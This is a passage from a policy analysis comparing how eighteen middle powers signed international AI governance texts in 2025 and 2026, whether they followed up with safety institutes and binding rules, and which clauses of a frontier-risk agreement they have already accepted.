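| *Date of list* | 11 Feb 2025 | Undated, after 24 Feb 2026 | 21 Sept 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Oct 2026 | Undated, as of July 2026 |
| Australia | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Declined | Signed |
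| Brazil | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Not invited | Unknown |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Signed |
| France | Signed | Signed | Later (press reports) | Signed | Unknown | EU | EU | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Later | EU | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Not invited | Unknown |
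| Indonesia | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Not invited | Unknown |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Later | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Not invited | Signed |
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Later | EU | Signed |
| Norway | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Later | Signed | Signed |
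| Saudi Arabia | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not invited | Unknown |
| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Not invited | Signed |
| South Africa | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Not invited | Unknown |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Not invited | Signed |
| Türkiye | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Declined | Signed |
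| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Not invited | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | Declined | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| *Total signed* | 15 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The Council of Europe convention is the only one of the eight texts with a fixed rule on who may sign. It is open to the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped negotiate it. Other countries can join only by invitation once it is in force. Nine of the eighteen states therefore could not sign it.

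The table has 144 cells, and 78 of them record a signature. Of the other 66, nine are cases where the text was not open to the state, four are cases where the EU signed, and only three are clear refusals. Two of the refusals are by Australia and Türkiye, which have not signed the convention but still could. The third is Britain's refusal of the Paris Statement, the only one a government has explained publicly. A spokesperson for the prime minister told Reuters that Britain would sign only what served its national interest. The remaining 50 cells are unknown, so they are not evidence of refusal.

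The choice of texts also affects the totals. European governments or organisations convened five of the eight, while India, China and the United States each initiated one. European states therefore had more chances to sign, and adding BRICS statements or UN resolutions would raise the totals for Brazil, India and Indonesia.

### Testing the expected groups

Singapore signed five of the seven texts open to it, the same five as Australia and Germany, despite its reputation for signing nearly everything. Norway comes much closer to that description, with seven of eight. Its one gap is the Chinese-led organisation, and its other signatures are on texts that its neighbours and allies mostly signed too. Washington also had a particular use for Norway in Pax Silica, where it is to play a leading role in supplying critical minerals, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative*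 (2026). One state that signs what its partners sign does not amount to a group of states that sign nearly everything.

The comparison still shows a group of states that is strong on frontier risk. Canada, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and France did too if the press reports of its late signature are right. All four also endorsed the A Coruña text.

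India, Brazil and Indonesia all signed in Paris and New Delhi, but so did eleven others, including Norway and Canada, so those two signatures can't define the three as a group that favours development. The three do differ from most of the other states in being absent from the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the A Coruña list. Saudi Arabia is the only other state absent from all of them. Since nearly all of those entries are unknown, the record supports grouping the three by their shared gaps but doesn't establish that they share a preference.

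The Gulf states don't form a group either. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia share only the New Delhi Declaration. Oman is a founder of WAICO, Qatar and the Emirates are in Pax Silica, and Bahrain signed the American AI Opportunity Statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The region has ties to both rival blocs, but none of these four governments is on both the WAICO and Pax Silica lists.

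American allies often sign declarations without waiting for Washington. The United States did not sign the Paris Statement, the Call for Control, the Paris Call or the A Coruña text. On average, the ten American allies signed 3.1 of these four and the eight other states signed 1.6. Japan signed three. South Korea signed two, the same as Britain and Türkiye, and only its absence from both 2026 texts on frontier risk is consistent with waiting for Washington. The more likely explanation for the gap between allies and other states is that European hosts invite American allies more often than they invite Indonesia. A less likely one is that allies are freer to disagree with Washington because they have other ways to prove their loyalty.

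### Without the texts that nearly all signed

The eighteen states look alike on the Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration. On each text, two states picked at random did the same thing 75% of the time. Across the other five texts, excluding the convention that half the sample could not sign, the figure was 53%, little more than coin tosses would produce.

Norway and Brazil show the effect most clearly. Their rows are identical on the two development texts and opposite on the other five. Leaving out the development texts also brings some apparent outliers closer to the rest. South Africa and Türkiye stand out in the full table because they are missing from the New Delhi list, but on the other five texts South Africa differs from Kenya only over A Coruña, and Türkiye differs from Canada only over the Paris Call. Britain's row becomes identical to Japan's once its refusal in Paris, the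 best-known refusal in the record, is excluded.

| Group on the five texts | States | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Both frontier texts and A Coruña | Canada, France, Netherlands, Norway | France's late signature on the Call is known only from the press |
| One frontier text, Pax Silica and A Coruña | Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom | A late signature on the other frontier text would move any of them to the group above |
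| WAICO and none of the other four | Brazil, Indonesia | Either may have signed the Call late |
| WAICO and the Call for Control | Kenya, South Africa | Kenya endorsed A Coruña and South Africa is not on the list |
| No group | India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | The Emirates differ from Australia, and South Korea from Japan, by one text |

These groups are only moderately reliable. Seven pairs of states have identical signing records across the five texts: Canada and France, Japan and Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, Brazil and Indonesia, and the three pairs among Australia, Germany and Singapore. If each text had kept its number of signatories but they had been drawn at random, about 6.4 pairs would have matched by chance. The matches are therefore no evidence that governments belong to distinct types.

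None of the eighteen states is in both WAICO and Pax Silica, which is harder to attribute to chance. Four are in WAICO and ten in Pax Silica, and random draws would produce no overlap only about 2% of the time. Among the other pairings, the most striking overlap is that all six signatories of the Paris Call also endorsed A Coruña, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. With ten pairs of texts to compare, one result like that could easily be a coincidence.

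So the best-supported division between the states is whose organisation they join, and the Call for Control has signatories on both sides of it. The boundary between the table's first two groups is the least certain, because about eight of the Call's late signatories remain unnamed and any state missing from the known list could be among them.

For six of the states, official statements and national strategies offer a way to check whether a pattern reflects policy or circumstance.

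### Singapore

On 9 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, answered a parliamentary question about Pax Silica and WAICO. She said that before joining an initiative, the government considers its objectives, the interests in common, how it complements existing arrangements, and Singapore's overall interests (MDDI, 2026). Teo thought it "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons" between initiatives. She noted that Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China, and that she sits on a UN agency's AI commission with members from both countries.

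These criteria are broad enough to justify any decision, so Singapore's conduct is the better guide. It joined Pax Silica on the day of the launch. In a statement two days later, MDDI (2025) noted that the United States had invited it, called the declaration non-binding and mentioned new opportunities for companies and investors. China also invited Singapore to join WAICO, but eight weeks after the founders signed, Teo was still considering the invitation. The difference may be partly legal, since WAICO's members have to accept and then ratify a founding agreement. The number of founders China reports has risen by one since July, so Singapore may have accepted, though neither government appears to have announced it. If Singapore has accepted, it is the only one of the eighteen states in both.

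The strongest rival explanation is that Singapore, a small trading state on good terms with almost everyone, is asked to sign more often than most. Its long list of signatures may therefore reflect its diplomacy more than its views on AI. Its hesitation over WAICO counts against a simple version of this explanation, because Singapore evidently does not accept everything it is offered.

Singapore has also done more on safety than signing required. MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that Singapore used the New Delhi summit to announce a second international scientific exchange on AI safety. This fits Tran's description of states that gain influence by mediating between rival systems of rules.

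Singapore's mediating was visible in November. On 16 November, Combs reported that Singapore had signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China* (Shah, 2026) reports that on the same day, at the ASEAN summit in Manila, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for closer cooperation on AI with China. Three days later, according to *Lack of consensus should not be excuse for inaction, says PM Wong* (Yew, 2026), he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that a lack of full consensus should not stop action and urged flexible deals. A government with that view would be comfortable signing the Call for Control before the large powers did.

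### India

India signed three of the eight texts: the Paris Statement, the New Delhi Declaration and Pax Silica. Its government describes its priorities consistently. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit that governance meant promoting innovation and giving the Global South access to AI, as well as managing risks.

Hosting explains India's record almost as well. India ran the New Delhi summit and co-chaired the one in Paris, so it had little choice about signing either declaration. Only Pax Silica is left as evidence of a free choice, and India signed that during its own summit in New Delhi. According to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026), India signed soon after its foreign minister attended a critical minerals meeting convened by the American secretary of state. The group had formed in December without India. India seems to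 have joined to secure supplies of minerals and chips, which a government might want whatever it thinks about access for poorer countries.

India's missing signatures are no easier to read as a ranking of its aims. India probably stayed out of WAICO more because of its long rivalry with China than because of AI policy, since WAICO promises the training and access that Indian ministers ask for in other forums. India may have preferred its own diplomatic process to the Call for Control, as the other summit hosts seem to have done. The evidence for "development first" therefore comes from India's speeches and choice of summit theme, and its signatures add very little.

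### Japan

Japan signed six of the eight texts, all but WAICO and the Call for Control. Canada and the Netherlands also signed six, and only Norway signed more among the states in the sample.

Japan's missing signature on the Call for Control is odd because Japan signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, and the two texts overlap a good deal. One difference is the credit they give to earlier work. The Paris signatories list the efforts that prepared the ground for their own, starting with Japan's Hiroshima Process, in the version from the Government of the Netherlands. The Call for Control welcomes "recently launched initiatives" without naming any. Japan has invested heavily in the Hiroshima Process, and in 2024 it set up a group of about fifty countries that support it. A text that builds on that work does more for Japanese diplomacy than a new one led by Norway and Finland.

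Pressure from Washington is the obvious rival explanation, since Japan depends on American protection. It could explain Japan's choice in September but not in November, because the United States did not sign the Paris Call either. It also fits badly with Japan's endorsement at A Coruña. A better rival explanation is that Tokyo may have become more worried between the two texts. The Japanese government has not explained its choice, and both accounts could be true.

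### Brazil

Brazil signed only the Paris Statement, the New Delhi Declaration and the WAICO agreement. Its row is identical to Indonesia's.

Brazil's government stresses the UN and national capacity when it describes its policy. When Brazil chaired BRICS in July 2025, the leaders adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of global AI governance. This supports the view that Brazil prefers rules made at the UN to texts drafted by a few governments. Its national AI plan for 2024 to 2028, worth about 23 billion reais, includes a large supercomputer and models trained on Portuguese.

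WAICO fits less well because it is a new body outside the UN, with its headquarters in Shanghai. But AsiaOne reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which a government that cares about the UN could take as reassurance.

Investment is the strongest rival explanation for Brazil's decision to join WAICO. Forum Macao, which promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, says Brazil joined while it was deepening talks with China on digital infrastructure, cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama instead joined Pax Silica, according to Starr, and the only other Latin American founders of WAICO in July were Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Brazil has critical minerals that Washington also wants, so it could presumably have negotiated with either side. Its choice of WAICO is better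 evidence of a policy than anything else in its row, but it is unclear whether that policy concerns AI governance or trade with China.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has signed declarations on both sides of the argument about AI regulation. In June 2026 it joined the American AI Opportunity Statement, which opposes strict rules, and in September it signed the Call for Control, which advocates mandatory testing. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* describes the June statement as part of a commitment to a "trusted and inclusive global AI ecosystem", a phrase that would suit either text.

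The country's AI strategy, published in 2017 and 2018, aims to make it a world leader in AI by 2031. That requires advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The delegation to the June summit reflected these priorities. Middle East AI News reported that it included the technology companies G42 and Core42 and the investment firm MGX as well as diplomats.

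Investment is therefore close to being the official explanation for the Emirates' choices. It accounts for their signing Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration, and for their absence from WAICO, which three of the other BRICS members in the sample joined. But the chip trade also strengthens security ties, and security cooperation improves access to chips. According to a headline beside the main story in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. A state in that position has good reason to sign American supply-chain texts whatever it thinks about frontier risk.

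Investment doesn't explain why the Emirates signed the Call for Control, which the United States did not sign. Signing required little of the Emirates and placed them alongside European governments. But they need export licences from the United States, so their signature is somewhat more informative than Denmark's or Ireland's.

### Kenya

Kenya is the only one of the eighteen states to have signed all three of the Call for Control, the A Coruña text and the WAICO agreement. It also signed both development texts.

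Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 rests on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Kenya needs outside partners for all three, and most of the texts it signed offer some prospect of help, such as computing power, training places or expertise in evaluation. Signing them all is a sensible way for a government with little money for AI to seek help from several sources. On this reading, Kenya signed both the safety texts and the development texts for the same reason.

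Invitations are a strong rival explanation for Kenya's signatures. Organisers who want their list to look global need African signatories, and Kenya is an easy government to ask. It hosts the UN's headquarters in Africa, and the United States made it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. The Call for Control had only two African signatories at its launch, Kenya and South Africa. At the Paris summit Kenya also joined a coalition for sustainable AI, alongside Britain, South Korea and others. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) says that France started the coalition with two UN agencies and that Norway was invited to join. One of those agencies, the UN Environment Programme, has its headquarters in Nairobi.

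Senegal is a partial check on the Kenyan case, because it has had less of this attention. It is also on the New Delhi, A Coruña and WAICO lists, so an African government can sign texts across the blocs without Kenya's advantages. It is missing from the launch list of the Call for Control, the only one of the four texts whose organisers chose their first signatories by telephone. This suggests that Kenya is on the Call because it was invited, and that most of its other signatures reflect a strategy of accepting help from all sides.

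## Whether signers do what they signed

It is hard to tell from strategies and speeches why Kenya, or any other government, signed a text. It is easier to check what a government does, such as whether one that signed a text on testing frontier models has a body that can test them. Researchers have compared commitments with behavior for treaties, and their main warning is that signatories often behave better than other states because governments tend to sign what they already do.

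### Evidence from treaties

One closely argued case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Governments that accept it promise to let people exchange and transfer money freely for ordinary cross-border payments, such as payments for imports. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the Fund doesn't directly reward it. Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that governments accept such obligations to send a signal and keep them to protect their reputations. She estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

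Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came about four years before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund encouraged this by pressing members to drop restrictions before urging them to sign. Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Correcting for hidden differences between the two groups, such as a leader's belief in liberal economics, reduced the estimated effect of signing to 13 percentage points.

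Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both deter governments that don't intend to comply from joining and restrain those that do join, because they have staked their reputations on it. They attributed most of the fall in the estimated effect from 27 points to 13 to other changes in the model, such as how it handled time. With those held constant, correcting for hidden differences lowered the effect only from about 14 points to 10 for countries that had imposed restrictions in the past year. When they compared signatories with closely matched non-signatories, the result was near Simmons's original estimate. The two sides disagree about how much effect signing has, but both accept that the signatories were not a random group.

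Human rights treaties are a less encouraging comparison, since monitoring and enforcement tend to be weak. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified generally had better practices, but after allowing for other influences, ratification was quite often associated with worse practices than expected. Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty expresses a position, so a government can get credit for it, and perhaps face less pressure to change, without doing much. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* found instead that ratification improved practices on average, and attributed this more to people inside each country who had a stake in the rights than to pressure from the UN or other states.

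Most AI texts are weaker than any of these treaties. Simmons and Hopkins point out that a government usually has to gather support at home to ratify a treaty, and that breaking one violates the basic rule that states keep their treaties. Neither is true of a summit declaration, so it should deter few insincere governments from signing and restrain even fewer. Unlike the Fund, summit hosts also don't check a government's conduct before inviting it to sign.

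Hathaway's explanation applies most easily to AI declarations, because a government can express a position through an unmonitored declaration while taking on almost no burden. Neighbours' influence may apply too, since it doesn't depend on legal form. In another article on the Fund, *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), Simmons found that governments tended to make and keep commitments when others in their region did. That would fit the cluster of Nordic and Baltic states that signed the Call for Control.

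### Safety institutes after Seoul

The Seoul texts of May 2024 are old and specific enough for a first test. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten states and the EU commended the creation of public AI safety institutes and announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network", but they did not promise to found institutes of their own. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, at least four of the ten states (the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore) already had one, so they were praising what they were already doing.

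The other six were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and South Korea. All but Italy, which has no institute in the international network, now have an institute or have decided to found one. Germany took two years to make its formal decision, on 8 June 2026. In August, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still described the new body's scope as unsettled.

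Current budgets are hard to find for any institute except Britain's. It started with £100 million, and the government has promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Neither figure is an annual budget, so they don't show whether yearly spending is rising. The new money is part of a larger package, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a way to guard against threats, spread AI's benefits and help British AI firms grow. A budget can mix safety and development, much as a declaration does.

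No signatory appears to have closed its institute, but several have renamed theirs and sometimes changed its emphasis. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Canadian institute's new name refers to "measurement, evaluation and science", according to Schwab and colleagues, although British officials still used the old name in October 2026.

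Even the best-funded institute depends on decisions made elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. During those 17 days, British conduct would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to British priorities.

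### What the network has produced

The signatories built the network they had announced. It began in November 2024 and by July 2026 had ten members: the EU, Kenya, and eight of the ten states that signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but are not members. Kenya joined without having signed, and Schwab and colleagues list no evaluation body in Kenya.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The American institute hosted the meeting and promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency,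 NIST (2026). The United States has thus continued this work while refusing to sign most of the texts about it.

The network's published work is mostly about testing methods. Its first joint text set out points of agreement and open questions (AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). The first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes have also published their own papers. Singapore's is about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's is about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's is about what to prioritise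 when time and computing power are short.

The Seoul signatories had also listed bolder steps they might take together, such as sharing information about particular models and monitoring safety incidents. No joint results of that kind are public, though governments may share sensitive findings in private. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed to use the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking states, for sensitive reporting, and to explore joint evaluations. Canada had signed the Call for Control three weeks earlier and Britain had not, but this evidently didn't hinder their cooperation.

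### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Besides institutes, another kind of follow-up is regulation. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in nineteen jurisdictions and the EU. They chose these partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, and scored each on its economy, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, democratic institutions and part in international AI governance. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France without large gaps. The researchers acknowledge that the sample, though varied, isn't representative.

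Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched for laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. A document counted if it defined a class of general-purpose AI or addressed a risk specific to it. Any provision on loss of control, or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, counted automatically. They sorted the provisions into four areas (assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents) and recorded who bore each duty and how binding it was. Where a complete search of an area found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They left out defence and voluntary company promises.

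The paper identifies 101 documents with 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are binding. Three-quarters of the binding provisions are in four jurisdictions: the EU has 26, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, require a developer to evaluate its model. (The paper's abstract includes only the EU's requirement, but the detailed findings also include South Korea's.) Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

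These figures describe what documents require, which can differ from what people do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding rules makes it look more lenient than it is.

### Signatures compared with rules

Thirteen of the eighteen middle powers are also in this study. The table compares their signatures on the two 2026 texts on frontier risk with their institutions and laws.

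| State | Call for Control or Paris Call | Evaluation body | Binding provisions of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Both | Yes | Some |
| France | Both (the Call late, from press reports) | Yes | None beyond EU law |
| Australia | Call | Yes | Some |
| Germany | Call | Founded by decision of June 2026 | None beyond EU law |
| Singapore | Call | Yes | Some |
| Kenya | Call | None recorded | None |
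| South Africa | Call | None recorded | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Call | None recorded | Only in Dubai |
| Japan | Paris Call | Yes | None |
| United Kingdom | Paris Call | Yes | 12 |
| Brazil | Neither | None recorded | 18 |
| India | Neither | Yes | 1 |
| South Korea | Neither | Yes | 8 |

Schwab and colleagues finished their search before either text existed, so the table shows what governments had done before they signed. It can show whether the texts attracted governments that were already active, as von Stein found for Article VIII, but not whether signing changed anything.

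There is no sign that the signatories did what they signed. Seven of the ten had an evaluation body, but so did two of the three non-signatories (Brazil, India and South Korea). The non-signatories average nine binding provisions each, compared with at most three for the signatories.

Binding provisions are a poor measure of concern about frontier risk, though. Brazil's are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules, and Britain's are in laws on online safety and crime, none of which puts a duty on a model's developer. A fairer test is whether a country has made testing mandatory, the Call's main demand. Among the thirteen, only South Korea has passed its own law with a binding evaluation duty on developers, and it is not on either list. EU law imposes such a duty in France and Germany. The other six signatories of the Call in the table have none. But South Korea is a less clear example than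 it looks, because its Act doesn't name loss of control or weapons among the risks it covers.

A second test is the Seoul ministers' promise to define risk thresholds, which eleven of the thirteen states signed. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions had a prohibition that takes effect at a defined level of capability. Rules that require tests seldom specify what result counts as a failure. The EU and South Korea use computing-power thresholds to help decide which models the rules cover, but not which are too dangerous to release.

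### Signing without acting, and acting without signing

South Africa is the clearest case of a country signing without domestic policy to match. Schwab and colleagues found no provisions on general-purpose AI there. The government had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026, five months before President Ramaphosa signed a call for mandatory testing. This looks like what Hathaway describes, a government expressing a position in a way that demands little of it. But South Africa may also have signed to get the outside expertise that the Call promises.

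Norway helped start the Call, and it too is at an early stage. By October 2026 its government had begun work on a strategy for AI and AI safety and had recently met experts to gather suggestions. It will use some of these to follow up the Call (Urke, 2026, in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). This was only three weeks after the launch, too soon to fairly expect more. Kenya has no binding rules either, but its draft AI law would create a commissioner who could enforce the duties it puts on providers.

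The Call's signatories want governments to tell one another about serious safety incidents, but Canada, South Africa and the Emirates do not require companies to report them. These governments could share only what companies chose to disclose or their own officials discovered.

The United Kingdom is the best example of action without a signature. After declining the Paris Statement in February 2025, it kept testing frontier models, became coordinator of the network and promised its institute more money. The Paris signatories had asked for very little of this work. Britain's conduct supports the security part of its explanation for not signing. It gives less support to the part about global governance, because Britain has not yet given its institute any legal powers over developers.

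India did not sign the Statement of Intent in Seoul, but it has a safety institute. South Korea hosted the network's meeting in July 2026 but did not sign either of that autumn's texts on frontier risk. A researcher would not have predicted either government's conduct from its absence from a list.

### Wealth, timing and the number of cases

The Seoul Statement of Intent is the only text for which conduct before and after signing can be compared. Five of the thirteen states (Australia, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea) signed it before they had an institute, and all five have since founded one or decided to. Of the five states that did not sign (Brazil, India, Kenya, South Africa and the Emirates), only India has done so. If founding an institute had nothing to do with signing, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

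But all five signatories belong to the OECD and none of the others does. The effect of signing therefore can't be separated from the effect of belonging to a group of mostly rich countries with strong research, or from the hosts' choice of guests. Some governments may also have planned their institutes before they signed. Models also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, which gave every government a reason to act whatever it had signed. Germany's decision came two years after Seoul and three months before the Call for Control, so it could be a late result of Seoul, preparation for the Call, or neither.

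Von Stein and Simmons had about 3,100 yearly observations from countries that signed at different times over three decades, while the Seoul comparison has only ten states and one signing date. The Call for Control could eventually provide a better test, because states joined it at different times and the July 2026 data show what many of them had done beforehand. That test would need the late signatories' names and joining dates, most of which are not public.

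## What the patterns mean for an agreement on frontier risk

Lists of signatories show what governments have already accepted in writing. Anyone drafting an agreement on frontier risk would want to know this clause by clause, because a state that did not sign one text may have accepted similar ideas in another. Nobody has yet shown, however, that signing an AI text changes what a government does.

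The agreement would probably need five clauses. Companies would test models before releasing them, and governments would share reports of serious incidents. Developers would have to be able to shut a model down. Poorer states would get access to expertise and to AI's benefits, and an international institution would verify compliance.

### What the eighteen have already accepted

For each clause, the table first counts the states that accepted the closest wording in 2026, in the Call for Control at its launch or in the Paris Call. It then adds states that have accepted only milder wording, in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the Paris Call, the OECD Principles or the two development declarations. It excludes UN resolutions that passed without a vote, because they reveal little about any one member.

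| Clause | Closest wording | Accepted it | Accepted it or something milder | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory testing by companies (Call for Control) | 10 | 18 | None |
| Shared incident reports | Sharing information on serious incidents (either 2026 text) | 13 | 14 | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developers build shutdown mechanisms (Paris Call) | 6 | 13 | India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, United Arab Emirates |
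| Access for poorer states | Evaluation methods or expertise for every region (either 2026 text) | 13 | 18 | None |
| Institution that can verify | UN members explore creating one (Call for Control) | 10 | 13 | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |

If press reports of a late French signature on the Call are right, the first and last rows rise from 10 to 11.

All eighteen have accepted that someone should test frontier models. The Bletchley signatories, which included Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia according to the UK government, wanted "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" and public bodies able to use them (quoted in BusinessLIVE, 2023). Norway and South Africa were not at Bletchley but signed the Call. Eight of the eighteen have not accepted mandatory testing. One of the eight, South Korea, might well accept the clause if asked, because its own law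 already requires developers to evaluate models.

Incident reporting has the widest support of any clause that would require governments to do something new. The fourteenth state is again South Korea, through the 2024 Seoul Statement of Intent. The UK government said then that cooperation would include monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" where they occur. The list could grow. According to Brookings, incident sharing was one of the main AI topics at the G7's 2026 Evian summit, and France involved India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries. Two of the four governments missing from the list have therefore taken part in a summit where incident sharing was a main topic, though that is much less than accepting a duty.

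Shutdown has the fewest signatures, mainly because few governments were at the Paris meeting. Developers promised mechanisms to stop model operations "within their control", which would not reach copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded. The six states that signed in Paris did not promise to shut anything down. The milder version is the paragraph on overriding or safely decommissioning a system, which ministers added to the OECD principles in 2024. Brazil and Singapore had already adhered to the principles by then. Saudi Arabia adhered afterwards, so it accepted the paragraph knowingly, but it has signed neither of the 2026 texts on frontier risk.

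Including a clause on access should not lose the drafters any signatures, since all eighteen states have accepted some version of it. Thirteen have accepted a version specific to evaluation, either the Call's demand for access to expertise or the Paris signatories' aim of making testing methods and results more accessible across regions. Such a clause may even attract states, because it gives governments that can't test models themselves something in return for accepting the other clauses.

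Judging by the number of signatures, a shutdown clause would lose the most states. I still expect a verification clause to be harder to keep in a draft, because the ten governments in that row agreed only to explore an institution. None has agreed to create one or to admit its inspectors. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which the fourth column adds, accepted even less. They agreed that "results" are urgently needed in verification and other areas, but not on a body to deliver them.

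Of the eighteen states, only Canada, the Netherlands and Norway have accepted the closest wording on all five clauses, with France a probable fourth. At the other end, India and Indonesia have accepted only testing and access, and only in the milder forms.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Call for Control, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Middle powers have done this before. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and South Korea planned a high-level briefing for its presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, before its change of government.

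Four outsiders briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Their proposals, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported them, overlapped most on incidents:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.
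- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries notify one another of incidents that matter for global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had suffered a cyberattack involving an autonomous agent in July, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step.

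The order of difficulty matches the signatures fairly well. Only Amodei went into detail on verification, asking for systems that let states assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. He also proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. Seven weeks later, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which contains no such condition.

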